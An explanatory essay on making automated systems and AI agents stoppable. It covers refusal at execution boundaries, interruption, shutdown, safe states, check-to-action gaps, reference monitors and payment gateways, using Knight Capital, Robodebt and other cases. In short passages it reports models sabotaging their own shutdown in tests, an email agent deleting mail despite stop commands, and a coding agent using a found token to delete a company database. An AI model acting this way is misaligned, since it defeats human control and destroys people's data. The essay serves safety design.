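# Interruptibility and non-bypassable refusal: building automated systems that can be stopped, and the limits of off-switches

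## Refusing, interrupting and shutting down: the basic ideas

An automated system is interruptible if someone outside it can halt or redirect it while it runs. The checks around a system provide non-bypassable refusal if every route to a harmful effect passes through a point that can block it. Both ideas are much older than artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, traces them to rules such as an American law of 1893, which required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. The European Union's AI Act now requires that high-risk AI systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". What a halt can achieve and which states are safe depend on when the stop arrives and what the system is doing at the time.

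### From record to effect

An automated system that acts on stored data works in rounds. In each round, it reads a record and proposes an action. If the proposal passes a check, the action takes effect and the system records the result, so the next round starts from the new record. The *controlled system* is the program, machine or AI agent whose actions the check should limit. The *recorded state* is the stored data that the controlled system treats as fact.

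Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. It reads a ledger that lists each invoice's amount, the supplier's bank account and whether the invoice has been paid. It picks an invoice that is due and proposes a transfer. A check compares the proposal with the company's rules, the bank moves the money, and the agent marks the invoice as paid. Or suppose a controller fills a fuel tank. It reads a level gauge and proposes to hold the inlet valve open. A check compares the level with an upper limit, fuel flows in, and the gauge's next reading records what happened.

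The invoice agent and the tank controller can both do harm while following their instructions exactly, because the information they act on can be wrong. If someone pays an invoice by hand on Friday and forgets to update the ledger, the agent pays it again on Monday. If the gauge's float sticks at 60%, the controller keeps filling a full tank. The invoice agent can also make its own ledger wrong, because it pays an invoice and records the payment in separate steps. If it crashes after paying but before recording the payment, the invoice is still marked unpaid, and the agent may well pay it again after a restart.

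### Where a stop can fall

*Refusal* blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. It happens at the *execution boundary*, which Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, define as the last point at which something can still deny an action before it has an outside effect. They note that a boundary covers only the kinds of action and the routes that its designers declared, and that whether every real route passes through it depends on the installation. They also note that a decision can become outdated if evidence expires, rules change, or the agent alters the proposal after someone has approved it. For example, an approval to pay 4,000 euros into one bank account should no longer be valid once the account number has changed.

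The great advantage of a refusal is that it leaves nothing to undo. But the action doesn't happen, so a mistaken refusal leaves an honest supplier waiting for payment. The ledger also still shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent will probably propose the same payment on the next round, and the check has to block it every time until someone corrects the entry. A milder form of refusal is *escalation*, which holds the action until a person or another system has decided on it.

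*Interruption* halts or redirects a system that is already running, and it is only useful when the effect takes time. If a tank takes an hour to fill, closing the valve halfway through keeps out the second half of the fuel but doesn't remove the first. Stopping a batch of fifty payments after the twentieth likewise prevents the last thirty but doesn't reverse the ones already made. A single transfer leaves almost no time to interrupt it, because the money has usually left before anyone notices a problem.

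Some half-done work can be reversed. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) set out the idea that lets databases do this. A transaction takes effect completely or not at all, and its effects survive later failures. If a transfer between two accounts in the same database breaks off midway, the database restores the old balances. This works only for actions that can be undone. Gray told Dr. Dobb's in an interview that it is very hard to undo drilling a hole in a piece of metal or firing a missile. One can at most compensate for such actions. A company that has paid a fraudster can demand the money back and may get it, but the demand is a new action that can also fail.

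*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for AI agents built around this distinction. While an agent works on a task, Cordon applies its file changes to a shadow copy and holds its outgoing messages and network requests in an outbox. It then checks the task as a whole and either releases or discards them. It waits because single steps can look harmless. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain a secret key, summarise them, and draft a message to the on-call team. Each step is routine, but together they may leak the key. In the developers' own tests on 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent let a forbidden effect through in all 45. Checks adapted from existing defences caught 14 in time, and Cordon caught all 45. Holding back outward actions in this way leaves more time to refuse them, but adds some delay and approvals.

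*Shutdown* uses an off-switch to stop the whole system, which prevents every future action, including useful ones. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for US policymakers, that such measures range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting an entire data centre, and that the broader ones disrupt more bystanders. Like interruption, shutdown cannot undo past actions. It also may not end everything the system started, since, as Perez observes, a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. If the invoice agent has queued ten payments with the bank for Friday, switching it off on Thursday does not stop them, and someone has to cancel each one.

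### Safe states, and systems that cannot simply stop

The *safe state* is the condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, use a slightly weaker standard of no "unreasonable risk", which is probably all that engineering can achieve. They also adopt a point from earlier work on real-time computing, that the safe state is a property of the controlled object, not the computer. The fuel tank is in a safe state when its inlet valve is closed, so switching off the controller while the valve is open does not make the tank safe.

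A *fail-safe* design goes to the safe state when it loses power, signal or permission. On the tank, a spring pushes the valve shut and a powered actuator holds it open. If the power fails, the valve closes, even with no software running and nobody present. Whether a valve should open or close on failure depends on the process. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), gives the example of a heat exchanger in which overheating is the danger. When air pressure is lost, a valve supplying steam should close, while one supplying refrigerant should open.

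Losing a signal can also be dangerous. If a temperature sensor sends a stronger signal when the process is hotter, the controller can't distinguish a failed signal from a cold process, so it adds heat, and the high-temperature alarm stays silent. LANL recommends reversing the signal wherever high values are the dangerous ones. A tank's level transmitter would then send zero output when the tank is full, so if the transmitter failed, the controller would treat the tank as full and close the fill valve.

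"Fail-safe" covers only the failures that the designer had in mind. The LANL guide leaves out faults inside the instruments. AIChE's *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a valve that stayed closed after a mechanical linkage failed, and warns that dirt or rust can make a valve stick. The tank's stuck float is a similar failure, because it keeps sending a normal signal for 60%.

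Many systems are safe at rest, so refusing and shutting down have little downside, but stopping other systems can be dangerous. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) contrasts nuclear plants, which can protect themselves mainly by shutting down, with aircraft, whose crews can't always switch a system off. A chemical plant lies somewhere between the two. An abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process was containing, and machinery standards accordingly distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled wind-down. A bank transfer poses the same problem on a smaller scale. The program can safely stop before or after the transfer, but if it freezes after debiting one account and before crediting the other, the money is in neither.

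A larger example came in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a blackout cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote team to confirm before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Outside experts suspected that lost mobile coverage also cut the cars off from the remote team, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The city's mayor said there had been reports of Waymos blocking some emergency vehicles. Waiting for confirmation is a form of escalation, and it is a sensible precaution for one car at one junction, but with about 1,000 of the company's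 cars in the city it was a hazard to everyone else. Stolte and colleagues had argued four years earlier that whether a safe state is suitable depends on the neighbouring systems, which on a road means the other traffic.

When stopping is unsafe, a system has to keep working through a fault. Stolte and colleagues call it *fail-operational* if it keeps its full normal performance and *fail-degraded* if it continues safely with less. Their example is electronic steering with two motors. If one motor fails, it stops exerting force, which is the safe state for that motor, and the car stays steerable if the other motor is strong enough. In a design of this kind, a mistaken stop also counts as a danger. The safety goals in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), for example, include a rule against deactivating the driving function by mistake.

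Anyone building a boundary therefore has to decide, for each action, what happens if the boundary refuses it. Leaving an invoice unpaid for a day is almost always harmless. Leaving a fuel tank unfilled is usually harmless too, but it can be dangerous if the tank supplies a hospital's emergency generator.

### The model and the program around it

An AI agent consists of a model and the program around it, which are easy to confuse. The model takes in text and other data and produces output. The program is ordinary software that holds the credentials (the passwords and digital keys for bank accounts, mailboxes and so on) and carries out requests. *How tool use works*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The program sends the model a message and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a structured request that names a tool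 and its inputs. The program then runs the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

When the invoice agent's model emits a request to transfer 4,000 euros, no money has moved yet. The program still has to submit the transfer to the bank, and the execution boundary belongs between the request and that submission. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of agent security, gives the general design rule that planning and action should stay far enough apart for a check to delay or block an unsafe decision before it has side effects.

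A stop imposed on the program therefore does not need the model's cooperation. Revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt the program whatever the model produces, as Perez argues. In tests, some models have tried to sabotage their own shutdown, but even then their output does nothing until a program executes it.

An incident from February 2026 shows the difference between telling an agent to stop and shutting it down. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported that the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its earlier conversation to save space, then began deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in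 a post that PC Gamer quoted in *I had to RUN to my Mac mini*. The typed commands were only more input for the model, and Yue had to end the program on the computer that hosted it. This is one user's account of one agent, but the mechanism is general. A model can lose an instruction or follow other instructions over it, whereas ending the program prevents it from making further requests.

The division is less clear in some installations. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A single request can trigger several tool operations before the customer's program receives a response, so a check in that program cannot intercept each one. Other tools let a model run commands on the machine that hosts its program. If those commands can access the program's own files and settings, the model can use them to change the software meant to restrain it, and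 the program will carry out the changes.

### Two questions for any boundary

One test of a boundary is whether it can block the action. For the invoice agent, this depends on whether any route to the bank avoids the check, and whether the check is applied to the final proposal or to an earlier draft. For the tank, it depends on whether the valve actually closes, and whether the check has any source of information besides the gauge, which may be stuck.

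The other question is whether the controlled system can affect the boundary. Suppose the check on payments uses a list of approved suppliers, and the list is in the same ledger that the agent is allowed to edit. The agent can then get a payment through the check by adding a name to the list, and it might do so by mistake while tidying up the records. The question also applies to the tank controller, which has no intentions. If the upper-limit check runs as part of the controller's own software, a crash that freezes the valve open also disables the check.

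## Deciding when a system must refuse to act on its records

A check on an automated system compares each proposal with a record, and the record may be bad. It can be stale, like the invoice agent's ledger after someone makes a payment by hand. It can be wrong from the start, because a clerk typed 40,000 instead of 4,000. It can be missing or forged, as when a fraudster emails the accounts department "new bank details" for a real supplier. A person handling payments may notice that something looks odd and set the invoice aside. A program does so only if its designers have specified when it must. Without such a rule, it will make payments based on bad records.

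Better record-keeping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In 1981 Gray estimated, citing experience with business systems in Japan, that even under very careful management at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of a data-entry or authorisation error. The designer therefore has to decide how much doubt about a record should make the system refuse to act on it.

### The break-even point

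Suppose that paying an invoice of 4,000 euros on time saves a late fee of 20 euros, while paying the wrong account loses the whole 4,000. Counting the fee as one unit, a correct payment gains 1 and a wrong one loses 200. If *p* is the chance that the record is wrong, and refusing counts as zero, the average result of paying is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 200

This is positive only when *p* is below 1/201, or about 0.5%. More generally, acting yields an expected gain when *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a correct action and *L* is the loss from a wrong one. If one payment in 100 were based on a bad record, 100 payments would gain 99 units and lose 200.

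The threshold depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. If the bank can recall nine mistaken payments in ten, the average loss per mistake falls from 200 to 20, and paying is worthwhile up to a 1 in 21 chance that the record is wrong. If reversing a mistake costs no more than a correct action gains, the system can act even when the record is as likely to be wrong as right.

Speed, by contrast, lowers the threshold, because a fast system can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Suppose the invoice agent keeps failing to record a payment and makes it again on every round. Acting on a correct record still gains only one unit, but if ten duplicates go out before somebody intervenes, the loss is 2,000 units and the threshold drops to 1 in 2,001. Designers rarely know these numbers so precisely, but rough values are enough to show that a slow, reversible action can proceed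 on evidence that would be far too weak for a fast, irreversible one.

### Knight Capital, Robodebt and a deleted database

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. This happened because one program lacked information that another had. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's router filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. The router had once used code that counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight retired that code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether the old code still worked.

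In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router, but missed the eighth, which still had old code on it. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on that code. When orders with this flag reached the eighth server, the old code ran and kept sending orders because it had no count of completed shares. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, which cost Knight roughly $10 million a minute.

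Knight had limits but did not enforce them at the point where orders left. The account in which the unexplained trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Staff had to watch the main monitoring tool and already know the limits, because the tool did not display them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven good servers, which activated the old code there as well. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison could have stopped the trading without anyone understanding the fault. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

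In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the missing record was a person's income in a particular fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system sent the person a request for proof that they had reported correctly. If they didn't provide it, the government demanded repayment.

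Someone might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. The annual total of 13,000 dollars averages 500 a fortnight, so the system would infer 500 dollars of unreported income in every fortnight the person spent on benefits.

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the finding that, if the results of the scheme's pilot held at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. If all of those were wrong, acting would have been justified only if a correct debt was worth at least one and a half times the harm of a wrong one. But the decision-makers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, which left out the harm to people who owed nothing. Nor did a person catch the errors later. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart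 of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people of them.

The government eventually repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) gives slightly higher totals and puts the number of people who faced unlawful demands at about 433,000. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier settlement.

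A stored permission is a record too, and a system can rely on it wrongly. In April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that, according to the founder, a single request had also wiped the backups on the same storage volume. The outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token, a stored digital key, and used it to request the deletion. Railway's system accepted the key and deleted the data at once, as it would have for a routine script. But a valid key shows only that somebody once granted access, which is no evidence that anyone wanted this database deleted.

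Customers who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but requests from programs took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for programs. With the delay, a mistaken request does much less harm if someone notices it within two days, though such mistakes are no less likely.

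### Allow, refuse or escalate

A boundary without an escalation option must either allow or refuse every action, even in doubtful cases. Escalation gives it a third option. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) sets exact conditions for the three outcomes. An action is *admissible* if the rules permit it in the current state. The boundary may allow only admissible actions and refuse only inadmissible ones, and it escalates actions it cannot classify as either.

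The break-even calculation also shows when escalation is worthwhile. Suppose a review costs a tenth of a unit, or two euros of a clerk's time, and always determines correctly whether the record is wrong. Reviewing a payment is then better than making it without review if the chance of a wrong record exceeds 1 in 2,000, and better than refusing it if that chance is below 90%. But reviewers make mistakes. If they approve one bad payment in ten, escalation is better than refusal only when the chance of a wrong record is below about 4%, because each bad payment they approve still costs 200 units. Above that level, the boundary should refuse and wait for a better record.

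To make these decisions automatically, the program needs conditions it can test, such as a maximum age for each record. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, the chance of at least one change in *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Suppose the company accepts a 1% chance that a record is out of date. A bank balance that changes once a minute on average is too old after 0.6 seconds, while a supplier's bank details that change once in three years on average can be used for 11 days.

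A record can have a recent timestamp and still be out of date. At the Buncefield fuel depot, a stuck gauge kept showing the same level while the tank filled. Knight had a similar problem ten months before its large loss, when one of its trading desks used test data in a weekend drill, kept using it after the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. A useful refusal condition therefore covers where a record came from as well as its age.

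Expiry can also remove a protection that someone still needs. Welfare files in Australia could carry a flag marking a person as vulnerable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that these flags never expire automatically, and that staff remove one only after the person, or evidence about them, confirms that they are no longer vulnerable. This suggests that designers should let a record that permits a harmful action lapse unless someone renews it, but keep a record that forbids one until someone lifts it.

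The boundary should separately check authority by requiring evidence that a particular person or office approved this action, on this object, up to this amount. Railway's token met none of these requirements because it covered a whole account. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway was reassessing how narrowly its tokens could grant permissions. For the invoice agent, a change of bank details should need confirmation through a phone number already on file, because a forged email can include a false number. An entry that the agent can write itself should not count as authority for its payments. Robodebt lacked legal authority. The National Anti-Corruption Commission recounts that one government department had advised, before the scheme's approval in 2015, that the proposed averaging was unlawful. A rule that no debt goes out without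 a confirmed legal basis would have blocked the averaged debts from the start.

Limits have to apply to totals as well as to single actions. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would probably not have stopped them. The market-access rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset total or that look like duplicates. A total must include actions still in progress. Knight's position limits did not count orders it had sent that had not yet traded, which is like letting the invoice agent spend the same balance on ten queued payments.

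When a record is missing, the safest rule is for the program to treat the fact as unknown and refuse to act or escalate. Knight's router and the Robodebt system did the reverse. The router sent more orders when it had no count of completed shares, and the Robodebt process produced a debt when it had no satisfactory answer from a benefit recipient. A program can make the same mistake by reading an empty field as zero, for example by paying an invoice because the field for the amount already paid is blank. A dispute also leaves a fact unsettled, and the royal commission recommended that the welfare agency neither start nor continue recovering a debt under dispute or review, unless a law expressly allows it.

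### The gap between check and action

A correct decision can still lead to a wrong action if the facts change before the action takes effect. Fernandez gives the example of an agent that transfers money from a shared ledger while other programs use the same account. Suppose a rule requires the invoice agent to leave at least 3,000 euros in the account for wages after every payment.

| Time | Event | Balance afterwards (euros) |
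|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The check reads the balance, calculates that paying 4,000 would leave 5,000, and approves | 9,000 |
| 10:01 | Another program repays a loan of 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10:03 | The agent's program sends the approved 4,000 | 2,000 |

The check applied the right rule to the right balance, and the loan repayment was legitimate. But by 10:03 the payment broke the rule, and a check then would have refused it.

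If relevant changes arrive once a minute on average, the chance of at least one during a three-minute wait for approval is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Many changes are harmless, but even if only one in 20 makes the payment inadmissible, the chance of such a change within three minutes is 14%. That chance exceeds the break-even level of 1 in 201 after about six seconds.

### What the atomic decision theorem proves

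Fernandez set out to show when a boundary can guarantee that this never happens. In the model, a system is a set of states and the steps between them. Some steps are the agent's actions, which the boundary governs, and others are outside changes, such as the loan repayment. In a *split* system, deciding and acting are separate steps, so an outside change can come between them. In an *atomic* system, they form one indivisible step.

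The theorem needs some action that the boundary correctly allows in one state and that an outside change can make inadmissible. Fernandez states these as two separate conditions, but the proof works only if both hold for the same action in the same state. There are also three assumptions about the surroundings:

- The boundary cannot prevent, delay or reorder outside changes.
- In a split system, outside changes can occur at any point between the decision and the action.
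- The boundary can read the present state but cannot foresee future changes.

Under these assumptions, every split system has at least one possible run in which it carries out an inadmissible action, and an atomic system has none. The bad run in the proof follows the same order as the ledger example. The boundary allows action *a* in state *s*, an outside change turns *s* into *s*\*, and the system carries out *a* in *s*\* based on the old approval. In an atomic system, the change can't fall between the check and the action. Either the system carries out *a* before the change, when it is admissible, or the check comes after the change and the boundary refuses or escalates.

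More detailed rules don't help, because the rules already gave the right answer for a balance of 9,000. Rereading the balance just before paying shortens the gap but doesn't remove it, because the balance can change again between the second reading and the payment.

The proof is short because most of the result follows from the assumption that changes can arrive at any moment. Fernandez acknowledges that there is no gap when nothing else can change the state, and that a split system may still offer good odds when changes are infrequent. The theorem is more useful for classifying real systems. Fernandez classes several common permission tools as split, including Amazon's AWS IAM and Open Policy Agent, because they return a decision to other software that then acts. A system is still split if it makes the payment in a database transaction but checks the policy before the transaction begins.

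Security researchers have long called this kind of flaw a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. The established fix is to remove the gap between the check and the use, for example with operating-system commands that prevent a swap. Fernandez extends this principle from a file's permissions to everything a decision depends on. The work also adds escalation, whereas the older analyses considered only permitting and denying.

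That addition matters because escalation usually makes the gap much longer. Suppose the boundary had sent the payment to a manager at 10:00, and the manager had approved it at 10:03 based on the 10:00 balance. The payment would still have broken the rule, despite the approval. Fernandez proves that escalation keeps the guarantee only if the system re-evaluates the action when it resolves the request, in the same indivisible step as the action itself. The manager's approval should therefore count as one condition among several. It establishes that someone with authority agreed to pay this invoice, but the boundary still has to check the balance, the account number and the limits at the moment of payment.

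### Closing the gap in practice

For a ledger, the usual remedy is to put the check inside the transaction. The program locks the balance, reads it, applies the rule, debits the account and releases the lock, so the loan repayment happens either before or after the whole sequence. Gray reported that waits for locks seemed to be rare, at about one transaction in 1,000, but transactions at the time lasted only a second or two. Locking a company's account for an afternoon while a manager considers an invoice would hold up everyone else. Gray also warned that deadlocks, in which two transactions wait for each other forever, become much more common as transactions grow in size and number. Gray proposed that long-running work hold no locks while it is idle. An escalated payment should likewise wait for approval without a lock, then run the final check and the debit in one short transaction.

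A version check avoids holding a lock during the wait. The program reads the balance together with a version number, say 17, and the database makes the debit only if the number is still 17. The loan repayment raises the number to 18, so the debit fails and the program has to decide again. The comparison and the debit must be a single operation, and the version must cover every fact the rule uses. Fernandez gives Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, as an example of partial coverage. Its admission check handles a single new object reasonably well, but another process can change a shared quota after the check reads it.

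Permissions that expire after a few seconds shorten the gap without closing it. A permission that works only once, for one exact proposal, is stronger. Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol issues and uses up such a permission in the same ledger operation, so nothing can change between the two steps. A single-use number also helps with the invoice agent that crashes after paying but before recording the payment. If the bank recognises the payment's number, it can ignore the second request. Gray recommended numbering the actions that a system holds back until the end of a transaction, so that the system can discard duplicates after a restart.

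These remedies work only if the database controls everything that can change, and it doesn't control the fuel in a tank. A lock on the tank's recorded level prevents other programs from altering the number, but a second pump can still add fuel. Gray advised delaying actions that can't be undone, such as dispensing cash, until the transaction is final. This prevents an abandoned transaction from opening a valve, but the valve still moves some time after the check. The designer can measure as late as possible and leave a margin for changes after the measurement. If the level can rise by one centimetre a minute and the valve takes two minutes to close, the program has to start closing it when the level is at least two centimetres below the limit.

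Atomic decisions also do not protect against false records. In Fernandez's model, the boundary reads the system's actual state. If a fuel gauge is stuck at a low reading, even an atomic check will let more fuel into a full tank.

### When refusal does the harm

Gray called a system unreliable if it does the wrong thing and unavailable if it fails to do the right thing in time, and he considered high availability clearly harder to achieve. A boundary that refuses everything would never let a wrong payment through, but it would also leave every supplier unpaid. The break-even calculation should therefore count any extra harm from waiting as part of the gain from acting correctly. Suppose a late payment would also make the supplier cancel a delivery, at a cost of 1,000 euros, or 50 units. The gain from paying correctly then rises from 1 unit to 51, and paying is worthwhile as long as the chance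 that the record is wrong is no more than 20%.

Designers can also easily mislabel an action as a refusal. Under Robodebt, people still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the government automatically withheld part of their income. For recipients, the regular payment was the normal state, so withholding part of it was a harmful act based on a doubtful debt, even if a programmer might describe it as refusing to pay a doubtful claim. A boundary built to refuse harmful acts should have blocked the deduction and let the benefit continue. Before writing any condition, the designer has to establish what happens to the people affected if the system does nothing new.

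False alarms are harder to deal with, because wrong records are usually rare. Suppose one record in 1,000 is wrong, and a check catches 99% of the wrong ones but also blocks 2% of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 payments, it blocks 99 wrong ones and 1,998 correct ones, so about 20 in every 21 refusals are mistaken. The check is still worth having if each correct payment gains 1 unit and each wrong one loses 200. Without it, the payments gain 99,900 units and lose 20,000, for a net gain of 79,900. With it, they gain 97,902 and lose 200, for a net gain of 97,702. The check stops being worthwhile only if each mistaken refusal does about nine units of further harm.

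This calculation assumes that refusals stay in force until someone corrects the record. A reviewer who sees 20 false alarms for every real one may start approving the blocked actions out of habit, and then the check prevents very little. Knight's staff received 97 automated emails about the router's error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A reviewer has a better chance of finding the real error when there are fewer refusals and each one includes the failed condition and the disputed record.

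The person affected by a refusal also needs a way to respond. The royal commission recommended a clear path for people to seek review of automated decisions, with plain-language explanations of how the process works. The invoice agent should therefore tell the supplier why the payment is late and name someone who can correct the record by a set date. If that date passes without an answer, the case should go to someone more senior. The agent should not pay automatically at the deadline, because that would treat the lack of a review as approval.

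## Placing a control point that software cannot go around

Rules about stale balances and missing approvals protect a company only if every payment passes through the program that applies them. Knight Capital's limits failed because orders could be sent without being checked against them. In the early 1970s, security researchers worked out what a control point needs to stop hostile software from getting around it, and current designs for AI agents largely reuse those requirements.

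### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locks and guards could keep outsiders away, but they could not stop a legitimate user from writing a program to read other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a defence called a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do, and lets it go ahead only if the list allows it.

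The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

- It must always run. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism themselves and need the same protection and testing.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and always runs.

Anderson used GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, to show how a commercial product failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off. The supervisor could not itself qualify as the monitor, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely.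 Testers had also broken into the system several times. Anderson gave little weight to failed break-in attempts, because a failure shows only that one team found no flaw.

The three requirements assume that the system identifies each user correctly, that the hardware works, and that nobody can steal the disks. A monitor for the invoice agent would likewise accept an approval from someone who had stolen the finance director's password.

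*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes *complete mediation*, a principle designers still use. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. A single check when the agent starts work is not enough, because an approval or a balance can change between payments.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system refuses any action that has not been explicitly permitted. (Here "fail-safe" refers to a missing rule rather than a loss of power, but the default is the safe outcome in both cases.) If a fraudster opens a new bank account, a gateway with a list of banned accounts will pay into it because nobody has banned it yet, whereas a gateway with a list of approved suppliers will refuse.

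### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that meets all three requirements cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a forbidden one can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "this never happens". "The agent never pays more than 10,000 euros without approval" is a safety property. "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is a *liveness property*, which such a monitor cannot enforce.

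The monitor has only the steps so far and the next proposed step, so it should halt the agent only if that step would break the rule whatever happens afterwards. An unapproved payment of 12,000 euros meets this condition, because no later step can make it comply. But an invoice still unpaid after 90 days might be paid on day 91. The record therefore never proves that the agent has broken the rule that invoices must eventually be paid, and halting the agent would only guarantee that the invoice stays unpaid.

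A deadline lets a monitor detect a violation but not prevent it. If the rule is "pay within 30 days", the monitor can tell at the end of day 30 that the agent has broken it. Halting the agent wouldn't prevent the violation, because the deadline would still pass without a payment.

A monitor also cannot enforce some rules about secrecy. Suppose a supplier must not be able to work out a company's cash balance from when the company pays. Whether a payment reveals anything depends on when it would have gone out if the balance had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run.

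Schneider's result is an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce. Many safety properties are still unenforceable in practice because the monitor can't block the step that would violate them. "The fuel never rises above the limit" is a safety property, but a monitor that controls one pump can't enforce it if a second pump feeds the same tank.

In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker published work on monitors they called edit automata, which can halt a program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. Suppose every payment must eventually have a ledger entry. A monitor that only halts can't ensure this, but one that inserts actions can write the entry itself. It can also hold a payment until the agent supplies an invoice number, much as Cordon holds outgoing messages.

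Editing therefore makes some "eventually" rules enforceable, provided the monitor can perform the missing step. To guarantee that every valid invoice gets paid, the monitor would have to find and pay the invoices itself, which would make it a second invoice agent that also needs a monitor.

### Building a gateway for the invoice agent

A *gateway* is a program that stands between the agent and the bank and makes payments on the agent's behalf. Before building one, the designer should list every way the agent could cause money to leave the company. An ordinary office usually has several besides the obvious one, the bank's interface.

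| Route to a payment | How to close it |
|---|---|
| The bank's interface for programs, which accepts a digital key | Cancel the key and issue a new one to the gateway only |
| The bank's website, in a browser that is still logged in | Remove every bank login from the agent's machine |
| A file of payments that another program uploads each night | Let only the gateway write to that file |
| A company card saved in a supplier's web shop | Delete the card from the shop |
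| An email asking a clerk to make a payment | Have the clerk enter the request in the gateway |
| A supplier's bank details, which regular payments use | Remove the agent's right to edit them |

The last two routes are easy to miss because the agent only changes a record or sends a message, and somebody else moves the money.

Next, the designer takes all payment credentials away from the agent's program and gives them to the gateway. The agent can then only send requests. The gateway should run on a separate machine, or at least under a separate user account, so that commands the agent runs can't reach the gateway's key or rules.

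The gateway then puts each request into one standard form. An agent might request the same payment by asking to "pay invoice 318 in full", to send "EUR 4,000.00" to a named supplier, or to transfer 400,000 cents to an account number. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), which describes a commercial control layer for agents, gives a similar example in which one agent asks to "deploy" a service and another to "release" it. A rule that covers only "deploy" would not apply to the second request. For payments, the standard form could contain the source account, the recipient's account, the amount in cents, the currency and the invoice number.

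The form has to include everything that affects the result. If it left out the recipient's account number, an approval to pay a supplier would also cover a payment to a fraudster. Without the invoice number, a second month's rent would look like a duplicate of the first, and the gateway would block it.

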